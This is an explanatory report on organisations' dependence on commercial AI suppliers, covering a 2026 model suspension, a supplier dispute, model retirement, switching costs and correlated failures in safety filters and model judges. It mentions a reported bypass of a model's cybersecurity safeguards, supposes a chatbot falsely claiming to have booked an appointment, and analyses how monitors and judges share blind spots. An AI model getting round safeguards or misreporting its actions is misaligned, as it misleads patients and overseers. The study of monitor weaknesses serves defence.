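A strong model is of little use to a client that has nobody to check the findings and install the repairs. Suppliers offer help with this work, but larger or more critical organisations tend to get the most hands-on support. Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, announced in October, provides strong models, threat research and on-site engineers. It starts with power, water, transport and government systems, so an ordinary hospital will probably have to wait.

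Usage credits are easier to distribute. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing, or up to $500,000 each if 200 organisations shared them equally. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and later created a $35 million credit fund for open-source work. In April OpenAI offered $10 million in credits to vetted security organisations, according to Dataconomy (2026). OpenAI has since announced a $1 billion initiative to support people protecting critical infrastructure.

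Credits pay for computing but not for the staff who use the results. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel covered 948 potential issues and cost $1.2 million. That is about $1,270 per potential issue, and the Linux developers still have to review the proposed fixes.

Small clients mostly get help they can use without a supplier's engineer. They can use the standard models to review code and repair known flaws, and a small security team may qualify for Defense Access. Open-source projects can ask Anthropic for free, regular scans. Nonprofits can apply to OpenAI for subsidised access, though OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying does not guarantee funding or model access.

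Some of this help trains the client's staff. Anthropic shares its code-mapping tools and reusable instructions with qualifying security teams, which then do the work themselves. OpenAI publishes advice on running cyber agents safely, such as keeping them away from sensitive systems and defining what they may test.

Many other clients will get help through an intermediary. OpenAI reviews security companies that want to build its models into their services, and its engineers help those it accepts design the product and its safeguards. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists Cisco and Cloudflare among the partners. Anthropic has a similar plan for products that handle alerts and incidents. SpecterOps, a security company with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said the model needed less than a day for research problems that had defeated earlier models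 despite several weeks of on-and-off attempts. The claim appears in OpenAI's own announcement, so it is weak evidence of typical results.

Hiring such a company may be the quickest way for the hospital to benefit from a restricted model, and it also provides specialists who can judge the findings. But it makes the hospital dependent on another supplier. If the security company lost its access to the model, the hospital's protection could suddenly get worse, and the hospital has no contract of its own with the model provider.

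### The Gates Foundation partnership

In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership that provides grants, usage credits and technical support for health, education and economic mobility in low- and middle-income countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard welcome it as a source of real services and public datasets for people whom the market neglects, at a time when open alternatives are weaker. But they warn that many projects will be built on one commercial model and evaluated with its vendor's benchmarks, and that the projects' future will be uncertain when the subsidies end.

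This is a prediction, not a finding about how the partnership has worked, but it is plausible. A network of clinics might receive $300,000 of Claude usage a year and have $100,000 a year of its own to spend on software. When the credits run out, it would have to find another $200,000 a year, cut the service by two-thirds or move to a cheaper model. Switching models would require retesting all the medical answers, which the clinics may not know how to do if Anthropic's engineers ran the original tests.

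Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose that the partnership pay for independent evaluation of the systems it funds and invest in open evaluation materials that work with any model. For example, local clinicians could write 2,000 patient questions in the languages their patients speak and agree on what a safe answer must contain. The clinics could then use the questions to test Claude, its successor or a competitor. By contrast, instructions that engineers have tuned for Claude might be of little use with another model.

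Their own work offers some evidence that assistance can leave useful skills and materials behind. Between 2022 and 2026 their organisation, Eticas, assessed 13 AI projects in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with GIZ, the German development agency. The project teams shared code and data and took part in the analysis. For a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee yields from photographs, the recommendations included representing women better in the training data and anonymising farmers' records before publishing them. Such changes take little work early in a project. Eticas and GIZ also published their method, so other teams can use it without hiring them.

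The assessments also revealed gaps that better model access would not have filled. One project, which gives farming advice in Kenya and India, had checked its answers carefully but had no plan for AI incidents and no structured defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Teams that followed all the recommendations earned no certificate or advantage in winning contracts, so they had little reason to keep up the work.

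A funder can provide that reason by making independent evaluation a condition of its grants. Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no major development funder that does so for AI. The Gates Foundation can insist on it more easily than any clinic can, because a clinic that receives free usage has little bargaining power over the provider. Anthropic has mixed incentives, because clinics that can test any model can also leave Claude more easily.

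The same applies to an engineer whom a supplier sends to the hospital. An engineer who adjusts a filter alone may improve the chatbot, but the staff will need to call again when the next fault appears. If the engineer does this with the hospital's staff and shows them how to test the result, they can check the next update themselves. Training the staff makes the visit longer and requires the hospital to employ somebody who can learn from it. Few small hospitals can afford that on their own, so a grant for a shared specialist might help them more than the same amount in usage credits.

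## Loss of access, forced version changes and the cost of switching

This help is useful only while the client has access to the model. A client can lose access because a government orders the model's withdrawal, the supplier no longer wants to serve the client, or the supplier retires that version. Warning ranges from none to a year.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent it a letter barring all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for everyone. It said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users'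 nationality in real time. Its other models remained available.

The order was aimed at foreign access, but it cut off Americans too because Anthropic didn't try to exclude only foreigners. That would have been difficult for a client such as an American hospital, which may employ nurses from the Philippines and treat patients of any nationality. To keep a chatbot running on Fable 5, the hospital would have had to check each patient's citizenship before answering a question about ibuprofen.

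On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again, including over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). The loss of access had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Clients that bought it through AWS, Google or Microsoft regained access somewhat later.

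The government feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a copy of Lutnick's letter described in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. There is a reasonable case for acting quickly when a safeguard on a powerful hacking tool fails, because nobody can take back what the tool has already produced and a long review gives attackers more time.

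Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed nothing dangerous. In its tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws. Anthropic also argued that no provider can make a model fully resistant to such bypasses, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting it. The company accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts.

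The two sides disagreed about whether one narrow bypass was a sign of a wider weakness. Anthropic had an interest in its answer, but it named the models it compared, so others could repeat the tests. The government gave no details of the security concern in its letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the decision was based on a risk evaluation. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision, a step this kind of letter does not require, according to S&P Global (2026).

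The legal basis was also doubtful. The department had long told companies that remote access to software on someone else's computers is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate such access. Legion LegalTech, a client with employees in Canada, sued the government to overturn the order. Legion would have had a weak claim against Anthropic, whose standard terms let it suspend a service that has become illegal to provide.

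Clients were lucky that the order came only three days after Fable 5 went on sale, when few organisations could have finished testing it, let alone built important work around it. If the hospital's software company had kept the chatbot on Opus 4.8, patients would have noticed nothing. The National Law Review (2026) warns that companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model were more exposed. It advises clients to list every system that could call a suspended model, directly or through another vendor's product, and to record when access stopped and which model took over. A client's own rules or its promises to customers may also require it to review the replacement before using it.

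When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported bypass in over 99 per cent of cases but flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints about restricted coding and blocked questions in basic biology. A client that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would have needed to test it again, even though the model's name had not changed.

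### OpenAI and Cursor

In the Cursor case, the supplier itself decided to withdraw, and gave much more notice. Cursor is a program for writing code that offers models from several companies. SpaceX, whose AI business competes with OpenAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026). The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided. Cursor would keep OpenAI's existing models until the cutoff but get no new ones.

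OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX, which now owns Twitter and xAI, would follow its terms. It alleged that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI also cited its growing responsibility for how clients use its strongest model, Astra. These are legitimate concerns, but OpenAI also sells its own coding tool and had just spent months in court against Musk. As with Anthropic's hidden safeguard, clients could not tell how much of the decision was about safety.

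Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of Cursor users' traffic. He added that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). The 5 per cent is an average, and a team that had built all its work around OpenAI's models would have relied on them far more. Such a team could have connected its own OpenAI account to Cursor and paid for usage separately, but not for autocomplete, background agents or the command-line tool, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026).

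The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the program, now called Grok Build, and adds Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). OpenAI said the deal contains stronger protections for its models and their output but gave no details. The companies kept the financial terms private, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

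Cursor's users thus spent 96 days not knowing whether they would keep the service. Those who left early went through a switch they turned out not to need, while those who waited were relying on two feuding companies to settle their dispute. Still, they were better off than Fable's clients, because they could always buy OpenAI's models directly, whereas nobody could buy Fable 5 anywhere for 19 days.

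### Retired models and paused functions

Clients most often lose access to a model because the provider retires it, usually to free computers for a newer version. Retirement can also improve safety, because a provider that keeps many old versions has to maintain safeguards for all of them, and attackers will look for the weakest.

Clients usually ask for a model by name. Some names refer to a fixed version, which should stay the same until the provider retires it. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer version at any time. A client that uses an alias avoids a sudden shutdown but may not notice that the model has changed. A client that uses a fixed version can test a stable product, but must test its replacement before the retirement date.

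The time a client spends checking new versions depends on how long each version lasts. Suppose the hospital needs six weeks to test a new version for safety and two weeks to approve it. If each version lasts a year, the hospital spends 8 weeks in 52, or 15 per cent of the time, checking a replacement. If versions last six months, it spends 31 per cent. Google promises twelve months' notice, with some exceptions, which is ample time for this work. Anthropic's standard terms require 30 days' notice to end the whole contract, which is less than the eight weeks the hospital needs.

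A supplier can also withdraw one function and leave the rest available. In September 2026 OpenAI paused tool use by its most capable models. Tool use means acting through other software, such as searching a database or running code. It is unclear whether the pause affected outside clients or only OpenAI's own work.

If a pause in tool use did reach clients, it would affect them unevenly. The recovery chatbot would probably keep working, because the application finds the leaflets and passes them to the model as text. A chatbot that books appointments could still reply to patients but could no longer book anything, and it might tell a patient that it had made an appointment when it had not. The hospital should therefore test what happens when the tools fail but the model keeps working, which is easy to forget when planning for a complete outage.

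### How long a switch takes

Suppose the software company had reached the hospital's patients through a service like Cursor, and had received OpenAI's notice on 28 August. The company needs four weeks to connect a new model and adapt its instructions, six weeks for safety tests and two weeks for the hospital's approval. The steps must happen in order, so the switch takes 12 weeks, or 84 days. Even if work had started on the day of the notice, the new chatbot would have been ready on 20 November, eight days after the proposed cutoff, which was 76 days away.

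The company could try to save time by testing parts of the chatbot during integration, but the final tests have to cover the finished version. The obvious way to save eight days is to cut safety testing from six weeks to just under five. A short notice period can make patients less safe even if the service never stops, because it encourages the client to approve a model it has not fully checked.

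A client further down the chain has even less time. If the software company took two weeks to tell the hospital about the notice, the hospital would have 62 days to arrange its part of the work. The hospital could ask for a contract that requires the software company to pass on such notices within a day or two, which would take the company almost no effort.

An order like the one of 12 June gives clients no notice, so their service would be interrupted for the full 84 days unless the model came back first. Fable 5 returned after 19 days, before the new chatbot would have been connected. A client that starts looking for a replacement on the day of a shutdown will often finish after the shutdown has ended, so most of the benefit comes from work done beforehand.

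### Data that must be rebuilt

Some changes also make stored data useless. The recovery chatbot finds the right leaflets with an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software company computes and stores an embedding for every leaflet in advance. When a patient asks a question, the application computes the question's embedding and looks for the nearest stored ones.

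Applications often measure nearness with cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers *a* and *b*, it is *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), where *a*·*b* is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |*a*| is the length of *a* as an arrow. The score is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose the old embedding model represents the leaflet on blood thinners as (0.9, 0.1), the leaflet on wound care as (0.1, 0.9), and the patient's question about ibuprofen as (0.8, 0.2). The question's similarity is 0.99 to the first leaflet and 0.35 to the second, so the chatbot retrieves the right one.

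The supplier then retires the old embedding model. Its replacement is just as good but arranges meanings differently, and turns the same question into (0.2, 0.8). The scores against the stored lists are now reversed, so the chatbot receives the leaflet on wound care. No error appears, and the patient gets a fluent answer from a model that was not given the warning about her blood thinner. If the new lists differed in length from the old ones, the comparison would fail with an error, which would be safer.

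The remedy is to recompute every stored embedding with the new model. For a few thousand leaflets this takes minutes. A hospital group with 50 million passages of clinical notes, processed at 1,000 a second, would need about 14 hours. The other requirements are often harder to meet. The group must still have the original text and permission to send it to the new supplier, and it has to check that the search finds the right passages. It also needs to keep using the old embeddings and the old model until the new search passes its tests, which is impossible if the supplier has already switched the old model off.

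A client can change the model that writes the answers without rebuilding anything, because that model reads the leaflets as ordinary text. It therefore makes sense to get the answering model and the embedding model from separate sources, and perhaps to run the embedding model on the client's own machines, since embedding models are usually small. Clients that have fine-tuned a supplier's model have a similar problem, because they can usually keep their training examples but not the tuned parameters, and so have to train again elsewhere.

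### What executives expect

In a 2026 IBM survey of 1,000 executives, 71 per cent said that switching would be difficult, and 81 per cent expected severe or critical disruption from a seven-day outage. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error would be less than three percentage points. Interpreting the answers adds more uncertainty, because executives were giving expectations rather than describing outages they had experienced, and companies could differ in what they consider "severe". Many executives also won't know which models their systems use.

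IBM sells models, consulting and software for running AI across several suppliers, so it gains if clients worry about relying on one. Its survey figures may still be accurate, and they are consistent with the switching example above, in which a careful client needs twelve weeks to replace a model. But the survey is better evidence that executives feel dependent than of how much an outage would cost them.

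### Reducing the dependence

The cheapest protection is to keep an older model from the same supplier approved for use. This was enough during the Fable suspension because Opus 4.8 stayed available, but it doesn't help if the supplier closes the client's account or has a complete outage.

| Remedy | Main costs | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Second hosted supplier | Integration and testing in advance, then repeated tests of both models | Both suppliers' rules, their government, and any cloud or chips they share |
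| Open-weight model on a rented cloud | Filters, monitoring and testing by the client; sometimes weaker answers | The cloud company, and the developer for new versions |
| Open-weight model on the client's own machines | All of these except cloud rent, plus hardware and technical staff | Hardware makers, and a few of the client's own employees |
| Tested manual procedure | Staff time and regular practice | Enough trained people |

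#### A second supplier

A second supplier helps most if the client has done the 84 days of work before it needs to switch. The hospital could then switch in a day or less, but it would have to keep its tests up to date. A short check of 300 answers at two minutes each takes ten hours, so checking the second model after each of four updates a year would add 40 hours of clinicians' time. Repeating all 30,000 original trials would take a hundred times as long as the short check. Most hospitals would probably choose the short check and accept more uncertainty about the backup than about the main model.

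Some clients can spread the work of switching over time by sending a small share of their ordinary requests to the second supplier. If 5 per cent of patients' questions went to that supplier, the software company would soon learn whether its instructions still worked, and its engineers would notice a changed interface before an emergency. But some patients would then get answers from the model the hospital had tested less.

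Service from two suppliers under the same government can stop for the same reason. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, another American developer announced that it was releasing new models to a small group first, at the government's request. *Fable's Return and Fallout* identifies them as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. A European hospital that used Anthropic with OpenAI as its backup would be well protected against a quarrel with either company, but a new American export control could cut off both. Two models can also share errors, and two providers that rent from the same cloud company can fail at the same time.

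#### Open-weight models

Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that a client has already downloaded. The client can keep using the version it tested for as long as it likes, even if the developer stops publishing new ones. A client that rents computers from one cloud company can also move the same model to another.

The best open-weight models still trail the strongest hosted ones on broad tests of ability, but how much this matters depends on the job. When Anthropic checked the Amazon report, it found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic was trying to show that the task was unremarkable. The result also shows that an open-weight model can be good enough for routine work, though it doesn't show that Kimi can match Mythos 5 on the hardest attacks.

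A hospital can measure the difference in safety between its hosted model and an open-weight backup by testing both on its own questions. Suppose the hosted model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000 and the backup to four. At 50,000 questions a year, patients would ask about 2,600 during a 19-day suspension. The backup would give about ten dangerous answers, compared with about three from the hosted model. The hospital would have to decide whether the other 2,590 answers were worth the additional risk, which it could reduce by passing all questions about drug interactions to a nurse.

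A client that switches to an open-weight model also loses the supplier's monitoring and knowledge of attacks across many clients. Anthropic trained its new classifier in under three weeks and applied it to every Fable client. With an open-weight model, the hospital's software company would have to learn about a new bypass, build or buy a filter for it, and install the filter itself. It could set its own thresholds, but a client with no security staff would often be worse off, because it would avoid an occasional outage but be permanently less secure.

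#### Running the model locally

Running the model on the hospital's own machines also removes the need for the cloud company, and keeps patients' messages in the building. But it's an expensive way to answer about 137 questions a day. If one machine needs ten seconds for each answer, it runs for 23 minutes a day and is idle more than 98 per cent of the time. The hospital would also want a second machine in case the first failed, and someone who could repair either at night.

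Forty hospitals that shared the machines would use them for about 15 hours' worth of answers a day, which is far more economical, though they would need spare capacity for busy periods. The shared system would itself be a small central supplier, and a fault in it would affect all forty. But the hospitals would own it and could decide together when to update the model, although they would still depend on a chip company for replacements.

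#### Working without the model

The hospital can also have nurses answer the questions by telephone. If each takes six minutes, 137 questions a day would need almost 14 hours of nursing time, or about 96 hours over a seven-day outage and 260 over a 19-day suspension. That is a burden, but a hospital could probably manage it with some overtime, particularly if patients with less urgent questions waited until morning.

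This works whether the cause is a government order, a contract dispute or a broken data centre, but only if the hospital has practised it. Staff need to know who turns the chatbot off, what message patients then see, and where to find the current leaflets if the search system is also down. A hospital could switch the chatbot off for one announced day every few months and count how many patients got an answer. This might reveal problems, such as a telephone line that goes to an office that closes at six.

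The more a client uses AI, the less realistic it is to fall back on manual work. If the chatbot grew from 137 questions a day to 1,000, nurses would need 100 hours a day to replace it, which the hospital could not spare. A software team that loses its coding model can still write code by hand, though more slowly, but a bank that uses a model to screen millions of payments cannot check them one by one.

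For the recovery chatbot, an approved older model and a practised telephone service would probably be the best use of a small budget. Together they would have covered the whole Fable suspension at little cost. The case for a second supplier is stronger once the nurses can no longer cope, but the hospital should ideally pay for one before then, while it can still wait twelve weeks.

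## Shared safety tools and errors that coincide

A hospital that buys a second model will probably run both models behind the same safety filter. If the filter cannot recognise a dangerous dose of a blood thinner, it will miss that error from either model, at every hospital that uses the filter. Adding another filter gives patients more protection only if it catches dangerous doses that the first one misses.

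### The tools and their owners

| Tool | Job in the hospital's chatbot | Typical failure | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Block or redirect risky questions and answers | A wrong dose reaches a patient | Llama Guard (Meta), Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) |
| Model-based judges | Mark the chatbot's answers | A wrong answer gets a good mark | Most general-purpose models |
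| Evaluation suites | Run a set of tests before launch and after updates | A dangerous update passes | Inspect (UK AI Security Institute), Promptfoo |
| Logging | Record questions, answers and versions | Nobody can trace a fault | LangSmith (LangChain), Weave (CoreWeave) |
| Agent monitors | Watch an AI agent's actions and stop suspicious ones | The agent cancels the wrong appointment | LlamaFirewall (Meta) |

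Many of these tools, often including the filters, are language models. A judge is usually a general-purpose model with instructions for grading. Anthropic's classifiers come with the model, but the hospital's software company can choose the tools in the table.

Larger suppliers have been buying the young independent companies that built many of the commercial tools. Cisco agreed to buy Robust Intelligence in 2024. Three other security companies made similar deals in 2025: Palo Alto Networks for Protect AI, Check Point for Lakera, and F5 for CalypsoAI. The cloud company CoreWeave bought Weights & Biases, the maker of Weave, the same year. Among model providers, Anthropic hired most of the team behind the evaluation company Humanloop in 2025, and OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software attacks a client's application to find its weaknesses. A large owner can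 pay for maintenance and bring a good tool to many more clients.

But OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo also creates a conflict of interest, because OpenAI earns money when clients use its models and would now own the software they use to measure how often those models fail. Without falsifying anything, OpenAI could be slow to add a test that its own models do badly on. Promptfoo's core code is open source, so outsiders can at least inspect the tests.

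Shared blind spots are a separate problem that can arise even when the supplier is honest. Suppose the hospital hires an evaluator with no financial tie to OpenAI, and the evaluator uses an OpenAI model to mark answers from a chatbot that also runs on an OpenAI model. If both models have learned the same false fact about a drug, the evaluator's model will mark the wrong answer as correct.

The two problems need different remedies. To reduce the conflict of interest, the hospital can have somebody with no stake in the result choose the questions. To reduce shared blind spots, it needs tools that make different errors, and it cannot tell from the suppliers' names whether they do. As Neumann and Singh point out, a moderation service that looks like one component from outside may contain a model, further filters and a review queue. Two filters from different companies could therefore be built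 on the same model without the hospital knowing.

### How often two filters miss the same answer

Suppose each of two filters misses 5 per cent of dangerous answers, and the chatbot withholds an answer if either filter flags it. A dangerous answer then reaches the patient only if both filters miss it. If their misses were independent, this would happen to 0.25 per cent of dangerous answers (0.05 × 0.05).

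Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several protections fail at once for the same reason. The beta-factor model is a simple way to account for this. For two filters, it assumes that a share β of each filter's failures comes from causes that defeat both, such as a shared gap in their training data, and that the rest comes from causes that affect only one.

If each filter fails with probability *p*, shared causes defeat both with probability β*p*. Each filter also fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)*p*. These reasons are independent, so both filters fail in this way with probability ((1 − β)*p*)². Adding the two gives

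P(both fail) = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.05 and β = 0.3, this is 0.015 + 0.001225, or about 1.6 per cent, more than six times the figure for independent filters.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both filters miss | Missed per 10,000 dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.70% | 70 |
| 0.3 | 1.62% | 162 |
| 0.6 | 3.04% | 304 |
| 1 | 5% | 500 |

A single filter would miss 500, so the second one is still useful at β = 0.3. But shared causes account for nearly all of the remaining 162. A third filter with the same weakness would only reduce the total to about 150, because the shared causes would make all three fail.

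The formula assumes that both filters fail equally often, that a shared cause always defeats both, and that the other causes are independent. It also ignores the small chance that shared and separate causes occur together, which makes little difference when failures are rare. The value of 0.3 is illustrative, and the true value probably varies with the kind of danger. It will be higher against an attacker who knows about both filters and keeps rewording a request until it gets past them.

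The second filter can also block innocent questions that the first would allow. If each filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of innocent questions, the pair blocks between 1 and 2 per cent, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured shared errors mostly in language models that answer questions or judge answers, not in commercial safety filters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models. It uses answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measures how often they chose the same answer when both were wrong.

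On Helm, the models' wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company matched more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

These percentages cannot be used as β in the formula, because they show how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. A filter can only block an answer or let it through, so two filters that both miss a danger have always made the same mistake. But the study does suggest that different models have learned some of the same misconceptions.

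Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined how such similarity affects one model's judgement of another's answers. Nine models judged, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered difficult questions correctly. The researchers measured the similarity between each judge and the model it judged as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair. The score is 0 for independent models and rises towards 1 as more of their mistakes coincide.

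Judge models gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and similarity and marks had an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this was deserved, because the models most similar to a good judge also tend to be accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation for individual judges fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family passed 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama, although Llama had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51 per cent to the smaller Qwen's 41 per cent.

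Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. They acknowledge that their results are correlations and that multiple-choice questions are unlike everyday use.

#### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Nikhil Garg, a co-author of the study by Kim and colleagues, later co-wrote *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), a critique of how researchers measure such similarity. The three argue that models may fail together just because some questions are hard. When they allowed for each question's difficulty, the excess correlation shrank substantially and became slightly negative for some pairs of models.

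But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look difficult, and the analysis attributes the shared errors to difficulty. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when the researchers studied them alone, but the correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. They could not decide which explanation was right for the Helm data. In the more varied Hugging Face data, they concluded that some of the similarity is real and depends on who built the models.

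For the hospital, difficult cases can be as dangerous as shared blind spots. Suppose nine in ten dangerous answers are easy to recognise and each filter misses 1 per cent of them, while the tenth is hard and each filter misses 41 per cent of such answers. Each filter then misses 5 per cent overall. Even if the filters' errors are independent at each level of difficulty, 1.7 per cent of dangerous answers get past both, about as many as with β = 0.3. The cause matters mainly because it affects which remedy will work. If the filters share a gap in their training, a filter with different training may fill it. If some answers are just hard to judge, another filter will tend to miss them too, and the hospital might do better to hire a pharmacist.

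#### Later studies

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) partly avoids the problem of estimating difficulty from the models by using questions that 100 people had each answered and treating those on which people disagreed as difficult. The errors of nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation ρ of 0.39. The formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, here 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never have been wrong together. Depending on the dataset and method, difficulty explained between 7 and 34 per cent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

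Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on a general set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, their average accuracy was 71 per cent and the correlation was 0.60. When *p* is small, β is close to the correlation between errors. If two filters each missed 5 per cent and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, nearly 3 per cent would get past both.

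Buying from a different company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different providers were about as correlated with one another as three of Google's Gemini models were. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found no clear difference between models of the same family and others in estimating quantities. Mixing strong and weak models seems more promising. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07 on the general set. On the safety set, a majority vote of eleven mixed judges was right 71 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok. But on the general set those three did slightly better than the mixed panel.

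In these studies, judges usually decide by vote, which allows weak judges to outvote a good one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, while the best model alone was right on 91 per cent. For 98 per cent of questions, at least one model was right. Either of the hospital's filters could block an answer without a vote, so adding a second filter cannot let more dangerous answers through, though it will probably add less protection than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest.

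### When many organisations use one tool

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that organisations can do worse as a group when they share an algorithm, even one that is more accurate than their own judgement. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can have the candidates ranked by its own staff, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or by an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

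If both firms use the algorithm, whichever chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, it would get a fresh opinion on who was the best of the remaining candidates. The theorem requires two conditions:

- When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking is still better on average than its second choice.
- The firm that chooses second does better if the other firm used a less accurate ranking.

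Under these conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the staff and that each firm will prefer regardless of what the other does. But if both use it, their hires are worse in total than if both had relied on staff.

Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 100, 50 and 0. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a staff ranking half as likely and the algorithm's ranking 0.46 times as likely. The algorithm puts the best candidate first 60 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for staff, and either firm gains by using it. But if both use it, their hires are worth an average total of 123.6, compared with 124.1 if both rely on staff.

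The loss in this example is less than half a per cent, and later research suggests that such losses need not be large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in its model of hiring and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve greatly if firms account for one another's behaviour instead of just following the algorithm.

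The theorem does not apply directly to safety filters, because one hospital giving a safe answer does not stop another from giving one. But a hospital that picks the best filter for itself also has no reason to care whether every other hospital has picked the same one. If they all have, and one hospital's chatbot blocks a patient's innocent question, the others may block it too.

Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated hiring by 20 firms that each interviewed a quarter of the applicants. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms had chosen at random. Some of that 20 per cent may have been unsuitable for the job.

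#### Faults that spread with the tool

A shared component can also spread a security flaw. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that Protect AI's database listed as unsafe. Some can run hidden code on a client's computer when its software loads them. The researchers searched for the models' names on GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 3,757 of the models (22 per cent) across 5,040 projects. Developers had also trained 419 further models from the flagged ones and used flagged models in 1,239 public applications on Hugging Face.

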